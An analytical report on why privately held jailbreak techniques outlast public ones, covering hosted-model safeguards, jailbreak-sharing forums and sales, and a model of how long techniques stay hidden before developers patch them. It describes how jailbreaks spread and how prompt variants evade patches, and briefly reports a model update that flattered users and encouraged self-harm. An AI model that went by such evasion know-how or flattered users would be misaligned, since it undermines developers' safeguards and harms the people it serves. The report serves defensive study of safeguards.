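# Why privately held jailbreak techniques outlast public ones, and what model developers can do about it

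## What a jailbreak technique is and what patching one means

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, describes a harmless case. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT which team would win the American college basketball tournament. It declined to forecast, but with a jailbreak prompt Riedl eventually got an answer, Gonzaga University, which turned out to be wrong. Developers worry that jailbreaks will also work on requests about weapons or computer break-ins.

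Privately held jailbreak techniques tend to outlast public ones because developers are less likely to learn about them. Companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). A technique known to only a few people produces fewer reports and leaves fewer traces in the developer's records. Still, a public technique may go unpatched if the developer overlooks it or finds it too hard to block without also blocking harmless requests. A private one may stop working if someone else finds and reports it, or if a general change to the safeguards happens to cover it.

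### The safeguards on a hosted model

Most people use the strongest models over the internet, on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. When a model is hosted this way, the developer can put several obstacles between a dangerous request and a useful answer.

The developer first trains the model itself to refuse. How well this works varies a lot between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

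Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems around the model that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. They sometimes block harmless text and sometimes let harmful text through, and developers choose which mistake they prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass. Anthropic calls this zone the safety margin, and made it larger for Claude Fable 5, its general-use model of June 2026, than for any earlier launch. A larger margin causes more false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable model answers instead.

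Developers also act against accounts. OpenAI told Metz in 2023 that it warns or suspends people who keep submitting prompts that violate its policies, and sometimes bans them. Astra now also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts flagged as high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A prompt can therefore fail for one person and work for another on the same day, which may be why a developer cannot reproduce a report.

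The last safeguard is a review of stored conversations, in which staff and automated systems look for patterns of misuse. This review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can find a technique that nobody reported. It requires logs, and some customers insist that the developer keep none. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* offers eligible business customers zero data retention until a new system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud is ready for them.

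### Prompts, techniques and breadth

A jailbreak technique is a general method that can produce any number of prompts, each a particular piece of text. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, then sorted them by similarity of wording into 131 families. The earliest of the large families told the model to play a character not bound by the usual rules, and its variants circulated for nine months. Similar wording is only a rough guide to a shared method, because two prompts can use the same trick in different words. Still, the families illustrate why a developer who blocks one prompt has not necessarily blocked the technique behind it.

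Techniques also differ in how many kinds of request they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. The play-a-character prompt was universal on the first ChatGPT, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Users could attach it to almost any forbidden question. Some techniques fall in between, such as one that works on many requests about hacking but on nothing else. A claim that a jailbreak is "universal" therefore needs a list of the requests the finder tried.

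Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find on some systems, but they still exist. CNAS reports that testers found none in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on one Anthropic defence in January 2026. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

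### Who is involved

A technique's finder is the person who discovers it, whatever they do with it next. A holder is anyone who has a working technique and has not made it public.

Many finders are hobbyists. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student when Metz spoke to him, ran a website where visitors posted jailbreak prompts and voted on how well they worked. He compared a success to unlocking the next level of a video game. Most contributors are casual. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues saw sharing jailbreak prompts, 79% did so once, and only 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days.

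Researchers in universities, companies and non-profit groups look for jailbreaks to report or publish them, while criminals want the output that jailbreaks let them get from a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks, and reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with explosives. Developers have to serve ordinary users while keeping criminals and armed groups out.

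Governments used to act mainly as testers and advisers. Britain's cyber and AI security agencies, for example, supported bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The US government went much further in June 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the model's release, after learning of a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the end of the month. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it, CNAS writes, while Anthropic described it as narrow. Anthropic later said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones,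 could produce the one attack demonstration that the technique had elicited.

### From discovery to patch and back

A technique is **found** when somebody can repeatedly get an answer the model is supposed to refuse. This stage can be very short, and it ends when the finder posts the technique, reports it, sells it or decides to keep it secret.

A technique is **held** if its finder keeps it private or shares it only with friends. Shen and colleagues found that members of Discord chat groups, which people often join by invitation, tried to avoid detection by asking others not to post prompts on public platforms. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Holding ends when someone leaks or reports the technique, or when a second person finds it independently (rediscovery). The developer can also end it by spotting the technique in its logs or changing its safeguards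 for another reason, and the holders find out the next time they try it.

Once **shared**, a technique gains users, who make variants of it. The small families in that collection, with fewer than nine prompts each, circulated for an average of 42 days among two accounts, while the larger ones circulated for 208 days among 24. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread what works and drop the rest. That is plausible, but these figures measure how long people kept posting a prompt, not how long it worked. A group that had moved its prompt to a closed channel would look the same in the data as one that had given up. Sharing can also start again whenever somebody reposts an old prompt.

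The developer has **noticed** a technique when someone there who can act on it understands what it does. A technique can be reported without being noticed, as two accounts suggest. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, at the address the company gives for model problems, with screenshots that included partly redacted guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the only reply was automated. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December, reports a similar complaint from a researcher who had described several ways round Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that the company does not answer emails. Both accounts come from the people who felt ignored, and the companies may see them differently.

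A technique is **patched** when the developer makes a change that stops it from working on the hosted model. To patch the Amazon technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Then users vary the technique. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the most effective of the widely shared prompts that Shen and colleagues tested got answers to 48% of forbidden questions. Altering 5% of its words raised that to 78%, and altering 10% to 86%. At first, only the person who finds such a variant has it, so patching a public technique can leave a few private variants that still work.

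The developer can also restart the cycle. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1 later allowed searches for software vulnerabilities, which its predecessor had restricted. Users had good reason to want both changes, but an old technique may work again whenever a developer changes what its safeguards restrict or releases a new model. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that its safeguards still cover them.

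### Why a patch is not a software fix

A flaw in ordinary software is usually a definite mistake in the code, and programmers can often repair it with a small change. If the code is open, anyone can read the repair. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 publicly catalogued flaws with fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, programmers had committed the fix before the flaw was officially published, by a median of 18 days. But a fix protects nobody until it reaches their device. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of Android, took to reach Google's Pixel phones. The median was 181 days, based on only eight cases.

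A patch to a hosted model is easy to deliver, because the developer updates its own servers and every user gets the new version without installing anything. The repair itself is hard because it changes a statistical boundary. A classifier learns from examples where to separate the requests it should block from those it should allow, and as CNAS points out, no amount of training data makes it generalise perfectly. For the August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, produced new training examples from them and retrained it. This kind of patch moves the boundary for many requests at once, including some that nobody had in mind. Developers therefore report a patch as a percentage, and they should report the number of false positives alongside it.

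Outsiders often cannot see that anything has changed, and Shen and colleagues had to infer OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard from its effects. Between the June and November versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of widely shared jailbreak prompts fell from 67% to 10%. The November version still answered about 41% of the forbidden questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, yet it refused to add one and one when the request came inside an old jailbreak prompt. OpenAI had apparently taught the system to recognise the jailbreak prompts themselves. The success rate of prompts from smaller families also fell, from 61% to 16%, so being obscure protected few of them. Three still worked more than 80% of the time, two of them from Discord.

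Hosts can even change a model's behavior without telling users. In an example unrelated to jailbreaks, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention in June 2026 to an Anthropic notice about safeguards that would, without notifying the user, make Fable 5 less effective at helping to build competing models.

Some specialists doubt that "patch" is the right word. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) asks how a data scientist is supposed to patch a weakness by retraining a model. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. These views are more compatible than they seem. The Fable 5 case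 shows that a developer can close off one reported technique within weeks, though harmless users are somewhat worse off as a result, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks also allows for single techniques that exploit something so basic to the model that they "will take a long time to patch".

### Models that anyone can download

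All of this assumes the developer still controls the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what developers can do when they host a model but not when they publish its weights: monitor use, limit its rate, cut off an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model.

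*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Publishers can release a corrected version, but they cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

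A technique that works on a downloaded copy of a model will keep working on it for as long as somebody keeps that copy, even after the technique becomes public. People who run their own copy may not need a jailbreak, though. Casper and colleagues note that these users can switch off any separate filter and, with enough further training, undo the safeguards of any model. They therefore gain very little by keeping a technique secret. Someone who holds a technique for hosted models does have something to lose by sharing it, because the developer can still respond.

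## Where techniques are shared, and what has been measured

Many people still share techniques for hosted models, often with strangers. Most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who joined forums and chat groups and copied what they found. They covered the open internet well in 2023 but less thoroughly in later years. Nobody has published a count from inside the small groups that choose their members.

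### The first large collection

In the main early measurement, Shen and colleagues identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts from 14 sources. The sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups), three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets.

The researchers relied mostly on users' labels to identify jailbreaks. On Reddit and Discord, they looked for posts that users had tagged with words such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", then reviewed the prompts by hand. As a check, three people separately sorted random samples of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. The collection is a good record of what people called a jailbreak, but it may include prompts that never worked.

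Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into families by comparing every pair of prompts. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into the other (the Levenshtein distance), converted the count into a similarity score, and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. The Louvain clustering algorithm then divided this network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. This produced 131 families, 11 of which had at least nine prompts. The method detects only copies and light edits, so a family that seems to disappear may still be in use in a rewritten form.

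Part of the gap between the large families' 208 days in circulation and the small families' 42 arises because a family with more prompts is more likely to include an unusually early or late one. Differences in effectiveness explain little of the gap. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large families got answers to 69% of forbidden questions, and a sample of 129 prompts from the small families got answers to 64%. Sixteen of those 129 worked more than 95% of the time, and half of the sixteen came from Discord. Many effective prompts never caught on, and a developer who watched only the popular ones would have missed them.

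Of the accounts that shared jailbreaks, 28, or about one in thirty, kept posting for more than 100 days. The true share of regular posters may be higher, because someone who posts from both a Reddit and a Discord account can look like two casual users.

### The "Anarchy" prompts

The best-documented case of deliberate secrecy is "Anarchy", Shen and colleagues' name for a family of prompts that Discord members asked each other not to post in public. These prompts were particularly good at getting models to write pornography and hate speech. They first appeared in early April 2023, and by the end of that month the researchers had collected 18 of them, all from Discord.

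The prompts reached prompt-collecting websites 109 days after they first appeared on Discord, and Reddit after 142 days. The earliest Anarchy prompt in the data is dated 3 April, so they reached the websites in late July and Reddit in late August. In the first months of 2023, new prompt families had reached such websites about 20 days after appearing elsewhere, so the group's requests for discretion seem to have delayed the prompts' arrival there by roughly three months.

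Those months may not have mattered much, because strangers could join the server, as the researchers had, and OpenAI's staff could have been reading it too. Shen and colleagues did not report whether the prompts still worked when they surfaced.

The 142-day figure also comes from a prompt family that eventually spread beyond Discord. Families that stayed on Discord until the collection ended have no transit time, and any that never passed through the six servers are missing from the data. Other groups may well have kept their prompts private for longer, but one case isn't enough to estimate how long.

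### Whether sharing moved to private groups

Shen and colleagues released their paper in two versions, which give different impressions of where sharing was heading.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to May 2023 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| Prompts collected | 6,387 | 15,140 |
| Jailbreaks among them | 666 | 1,405 |
| Families | 74 | 131 |
| Where sharing was heading | From public platforms to private ones | To public websites, which supplied over 75% of jailbreaks from September 2023 |

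The claim in the first version relied on data from Discord. Three of the eight largest families spread mainly there, and the six servers yielded 295 of the 666 jailbreaks, compared with 205 from Reddit and 164 from websites. The researchers warned that watching public platforms might no longer be enough. But seven more months of data showed that by the autumn, most jailbreak prompts were coming from websites dedicated to collecting prompts.

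These sites were very public. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one of them, JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024. Anyone could submit a prompt, and the site added it after a brief check. Logged-in users voted for prompts that worked and against those that did not, and could change their votes later. The most popular prompts appeared near the top, so a developer could open the page and see which jailbreaks users thought worked best.

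The claim that sharing went private is therefore wrong for 2023 as a whole, but it may be partly true of where people developed jailbreaks. Families of prompts tended to reach websites last, so the websites' large share in the autumn shows where prompts accumulated, and people may have invented many of them elsewhere.

The "private" Discord servers in this study were also easy for outsiders to find. Shen and colleagues searched for "ChatGPT" on Disboard, a public directory, inspected the 20 servers with the most members, and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. Anyone at OpenAI could have done the same. Both versions of the paper therefore measured sharing that outsiders could watch, though some of it was slightly less convenient to search. The large share from Discord also reflects how the researchers collected posts. On Discord they took 818 posts from channels set aside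 for prompts, while on Reddit they had to sift through more than 80,000 posts of all kinds.

For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. Discord supplied 43% and Reddit 31%, almost the same shares as in the first version of the earlier study. The match is probably a coincidence, because they left out the prompt websites and added GitHub and security forums. But people were still sharing prompts on Reddit and public Discord servers two years later.

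Gasmi and colleagues rewrote each of these prompts in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2% of the attempts produced clearly harmful output. The rate ranged from 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of the rewriting probably broke prompts that worked in their original form, so the share of usable prompts may well have been higher than 2%.

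Gasmi and colleagues also scored each prompt for risk from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. They conclude that severe threats are rare in community forums. People may rarely find such techniques, or those who find them may not post them, and public posts alone cannot show which. The researchers designed their system to retest prompts for up to 180 days, which would have shown how long public techniques last, but their published results cover only one round.

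### Two million conversations

Conversation logs show what people type to chatbots, not just what they choose to share on forums. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled six public datasets of these logs, totaling about 2.2 million conversations. Most of the conversations came from general chatbot users. Two smaller datasets came from events at the hacker conference DEF CON where participants tried to break models, and another came from a site where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations.

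Creo and colleagues studied how sophisticated jailbreaks are and whether that was changing. They identified jailbreaks using toxicity, an automatic score for how offensive or hateful a text is. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. They then sampled about 104,000 conversations, spread across the datasets and the kinds of conversation, and calculated a dozen measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a compression program could shrink the text.

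By these measures, jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary conversation. The successful ones were somewhat longer and used a less varied vocabulary, but nearly all the differences were negligible. Users' messages did not become more complex over time, but the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates. This trend comes from only one of the six datasets, WildChat, because the others had no dates or covered too short a period. The researchers infer that there is a limit to what ordinary users come up with, and they reject the common picture of an endless arms race.

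Their definition of a jailbreak makes this result hard to apply to privately held techniques. It would classify a polite, successful request for help with a chemical weapon as normal and an exchange of insults as a jailbreak. When Shen and colleagues scored prompts that users themselves called jailbreaks, the average toxicity was only 0.15. Their scoring tool was different, but the figure suggests that many real jailbreaks would fall well below the 0.5 toxicity threshold. They found a much larger difference in length, with jailbreak prompts on Reddit nearly three times as long as ordinary ones. People guarding a technique also have good reason to avoid a chatbot whose logs end up in a public dataset.

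Creo and colleagues warn that if ordinary users can't get past a certain level, academic research may be the only source of truly new and complex jailbreaks. Publishing one could then let many people who would never have invented it copy it before developers have had time to respond. This argument is reasonable if ordinary users do have such a limit, but the study offers little evidence that only academics exceed it, since its logs would miss people who are skilled at finding jailbreaks and work in closed groups.

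### Reddit's ban and the places that remain

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak attracted 12,800 members in its first six months, according to the first version of Shen and colleagues' paper. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reports that Reddit gave no warning and cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. At about the same time, a well-known jailbreaker noticed that X, formerly Twitter, had added a ban on jailbreaking to its terms, effective 15 January 2026.

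Accounts of where the members went are mostly guesswork. PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with people from Reddit and that some users were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no figures and published the story within hours of the ban. Member counts for the listed Discord servers before and after the ban would be better evidence, but none have appeared. Developers also lost a forum where they could watch more than 200,000 people discuss which jailbreaks worked.

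IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers the remaining platforms, drawing on 2026 research by Open Measures, a threat-intelligence company. According to that research, people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, work on them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. The research also describes X as a place to advertise, often with links to Discord. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, called this view of X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". If that view is right, the new terms have not driven jailbreakers off X.

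This differs from early 2023, when most families started on Reddit and ended up on websites. IT Brew describes people working on techniques together in chat groups, so outsiders may see a technique only once somebody advertises or sells it. That would give its holders more time before a developer notices. But IT Brew gives no counts for any of the platforms, so its account of what each one is used for is better treated as an informed impression than as a measurement.

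### Offers for sale

Sellers of jailbreaks have a reason to exaggerate, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, point out that the security industry also has clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend. They studied 97,895 threads from underground forums, up to December 2025, and concluded that the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack is overstated. Newcomers want the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and people with little skill get more use out of ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that developers' safeguards limit new kinds of harm. However, their findings concern how much criminals gain from AI, and a few people outside these forums could still hold techniques that work.

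An offer to supply a jailbreak is weak evidence that the jailbreak works. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* from June 2026 describes several claims about jailbreaks but mentions no test of its own. On 8 June, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, without naming a price. A user of a criminal forum wrote that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots, and asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on Anthropic's newest models. On another forum, a user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's system prompt (the instructions a developer places before each conversation) within a day of the model's release. ZeroFox found no offers for Fable 5 on Telegram.

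Even if the Fable 5 claim was true, it may not have mattered much. Anthropic's classifiers are separate from the system prompt, so getting past one does not necessarily mean getting past the other. The poster also gave away the complete file, with a demonstration, on a forum that at least one security company was reading, so the technique was no longer private.

Advertisements for jailbreaks can also stay online after the jailbreaks stop working. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes what the security company Bitsight saw on forums, GitHub, Telegram and in direct messages between July 2025 and July 2026. Bitsight found a forum post from 2023 that still offered a free ChatGPT jailbreak, although OpenAI had made most prompts from that period useless by the end of 2023. Stevens writes that early jailbreak material was largely unverified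 and often did not work. More recently, users have moved from fixed prompts to repeatable procedures that they try on several models. This shift fits poorly with the idea of a ceiling on what users can do, though Creo and colleagues measured the complexity of text and would not have detected a change in procedure.

The better evidence comes from researchers who gained access to a service or traced it to its source. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2023 study of 212 criminal AI services that found only eight underlying systems. The researchers gained access to the services and got them to produce malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. So some of the services worked, at least for basic tasks on the models of the time.

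A more recent case involved Grok, xAI's model. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that in August 2026 the security company ThreatDown linked a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals to Grok and found that the service was reselling jailbroken access. The service was easy to find through Google and had a public price list with five tiers. This arrangement can keep a technique secret even from paying customers, because they type their requests into the seller's chatbot and never need to see the jailbreak. Researchers who collect prompts from forums would miss the technique.

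Other sellers avoid jailbreaks by offering models without safeguards. Patches by OpenAI or Anthropic cannot affect these models. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes one such service, which the security company Sophos found in August. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple piece of malware and received source code with an explanation in Russian. That supports the seller's claim that the service answers such requests, but Sophos did not run the code. It also could not confirm that the model was the seller's own, and suspected, with low confidence, that it was a version of Alibaba's downloadable Qwen.

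Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. They also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, and experienced users who taught newcomers to build their own instead of paying for a service. A drop in jailbreak offers could mean that customers had switched to uncensored models, so it would not prove that a developer's safeguards had improved.

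### Groups that choose their members

None of the published counts covers groups that vet new members. Security companies do get into some closed conversations. ZeroFox writes that it has direct access to criminals through covert channels, and Bitsight saw direct messages. But these companies publish selected examples, which cannot show how many such groups exist or how many working techniques they hold.

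The groups missing from studies probably differ from the visible ones, because the techniques people guard most carefully are the least likely to be studied. If vetting helps a group keep its secrets, the 142-day figure for the Anarchy prompts underestimates how long such a group can keep a technique secret. Many closed groups may also have no techniques that still work, and outsiders could not tell them apart from the groups that do.

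Developers are better placed than researchers to find privately held techniques, because even someone who never shares a technique has to send it to the developer's servers to use it, and developers may find it there when they review the logs.

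## Estimating how long a technique will keep working

A technique's working life consists of a hidden period, which lasts until the developer notices the technique, and a patching period, which runs from then until the patch. Researchers have long divided the life of a software flaw in a similar way. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2005) used the events around a flaw's discovery and disclosure to judge whether looking for flaws is worth the effort.

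Secrecy lengthens the hidden period but not the patching period, because once a developer's staff understand a technique, building and testing a patch takes about as long however many people were using it. A developer needs to know which period is longer, since better monitoring and reporting shorten the hidden period, while faster engineering shortens the patching period.

### A model of the hidden period

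A simple model adds up the chances that the developer will spot someone using the technique, see it after a leak, or get a report from someone who found it independently:

**Expected hidden period in days = 1 / [n(qp + l) + r]**

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of holders | 5 |
| q | Uses per holder per day | 10 |
| p | Chance that the developer notices and understands any one use | 1/100,000 |
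| l | Chance per day that any one holder leaks the technique where the developer will see it | 1/10,000 |
| r | Daily rate at which someone else finds the technique and reports it | 1/1,000 |

With these values, each holder has a 1/10,000 chance per day of revealing the technique through their ten uses, and another 1/10,000 chance of leaking it. For five holders, that adds up to 1/1,000 a day. Rediscovery adds another 1/1,000, for a total of 1/500. An event with a 1/500 chance of happening each day takes 500 days on average, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six.

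Individual techniques would vary widely around that average. If the daily chance of detection stays constant, the developer notices a quarter of them within 144 days and half within 347, but a quarter stay hidden for more than 693 days.

The next table changes one value at a time and adds a patching period of 30 days, which is also invented.

| Case | Hidden period | Total life |
|---|---|---|
| Five holders | 500 days | 530 days |
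| Five holders, p ten times higher | 154 days | 184 days |
| 50 holders | 91 days | 121 days |
| 5,000 holders | 1 day | 31 days |

A technique posted openly would last about as long as the last row shows, or slightly less if the developer's staff read the post that day. The private technique therefore lasts about 17 times as long as the public one. This ratio depends heavily on how quickly the developer can patch. If patching took 240 days, the private technique would last 740 days and the public one 241 days, a ratio of only about three.

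Rediscovery limits how long secrecy can keep a technique working. Even if the holders never leaked the technique and the developer never noticed its use, someone else would find and report it after 1,000 days on average. Rediscovery hardly matters for a technique with 5,000 users, because the users expose it first.

A developer controls p more directly than the other four terms. Raising it a hundredfold would cut the hidden period for a technique with five holders to 19 days. The 30-day patch would then take longer than the hidden period, so further spending on monitoring would do little to shorten the technique's life.

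### Where the model goes wrong

The patching period can be much longer than 30 days. Shen and colleagues identified five public prompts that got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer 95% of forbidden questions, and the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI's staff could have read it at any time, so if it worked throughout, nearly all of its life was patching period, though the researchers did not test it day by day. Such delays may be partly because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. According to *JailbreaksOverTime*, the safety training in deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, while developers can update a separate classifier much more often.

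The formula also unrealistically treats every use as an independent chance of detection. A monitoring system that misses a prompt once will probably miss the same prompt the next thousand times. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the system can recognise the technique, making p 1/10,000, and that p is otherwise zero. The average value of p is the same as before, but the expected hidden period for five holders rises from 500 days to 615. A developer that knows only its average detection rate will therefore underestimate how long private techniques last.

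Groups also change size. The "Anarchy" prompts spread beyond the Discord members who wanted to keep them quiet. A leak that reaches only a new user, not the developer, still matters because it increases n. If the five holders admitted one new member every ten days, the expected hidden period would fall from 500 days to about 203.

The value of p also changes as developers improve their monitoring and users change their prompts. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector trained on one month of data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but missed 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% when the detector was set to flag one harmless prompt in a thousand.

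These miss rates are far too low to use as estimates of p for a well-guarded technique. The jailbreaks were public, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector. The detector also retrained on its own judgements, a method that fails when a jailbreak is completely unlike earlier ones.

The model also leaves out the chance that a technique stops working by accident. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. Developers may have trained the newer models against these particular methods, so the result does not show how often secret techniques stop working by accident. But the effect could be large. If accidents alone would end a technique after 500 days on average, the five-holder figure would halve to 250 days, and half of these techniques would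 stop working without the developer ever learning of them.

Estimates of how long techniques stay hidden will be too high if they are based only on techniques that are still hidden. A technique that stays hidden for 1,000 days is ten times as likely to be hidden on the day of a survey as one that stays hidden for 100. If the daily chance of exposure is constant, the techniques hidden on any given day will stay hidden, in total, for twice as long on average as techniques in general. If the true average were 500 days, a survey of holders would suggest 1,000.

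Looking only at techniques that have been exposed creates the opposite problem, because it leaves out those that are still secret. A better method is to follow a set of techniques from the day people find them and count both the exposed and the secret ones. Nobody appears to have done this for jailbreaks, but researchers have done it for software flaws.

### How long software flaws stay secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is a RAND study of exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. RAND, an American research organisation, obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group that it called BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 2002 to 2016 and usually gave the date when BUSBY found a flaw and the date when outsiders made it public, if they did.

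Ablon and Bogart estimated that the flaws behind 127 exploits with suitable records stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. This does not include the time vendors then took to patch them.

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a set of methods that treats such a flaw as having lasted at least that long. To estimate the average, they also had to assume how the remaining flaws would fare, and they chose a constant rate of exposure, as in the jailbreak model above. That assumption fits their data fairly well:

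| Share of flaws exposed | Estimated from the records | Implied by a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| Half | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| Three quarters | 9.5 years | 9.6 years |

The main difference from a constant rate is that more flaws came to light early on. Ablon and Bogart could not tell in advance which flaws would last. They compared types of flaw, types of exploit, operating systems, and open and closed source code, and found no statistically significant differences in how long flaws lasted, though the sample may have been too small to detect any.

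They also asked people in the business how exploits usually end. Most cited code changes that happened to remove the flaw and, less often, rediscovery. None thought an exploit had been exposed by a leak or by a customer using it, although sellers rarely know what their customers do. BUSBY's own records suggest that rediscovery matters more than these answers imply. Of the 207 exploits, 69 ended when a third party found the flaw and a security advisory or patch followed, and 21 ended when programmers rewrote the code.

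Flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders did not last as long. Seven of the nine became public, after an average of 1.4 years. The model would predict this if more people knew about them, but seven cases are too few to establish the reason.

### The dispute over rediscovery

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured rediscovery using records of flaws reported to software makers. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it.

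The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The true rates are probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so most later rediscoveries go unrecorded.

These figures come from a revised version, published in October 2017. The July version had counted some duplicates that came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. Removing such errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. In July, Herr and colleagues had also suggested that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws attackers used each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government had kept secret. They dropped that estimate because outsiders know too little about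 which flaws the government holds.

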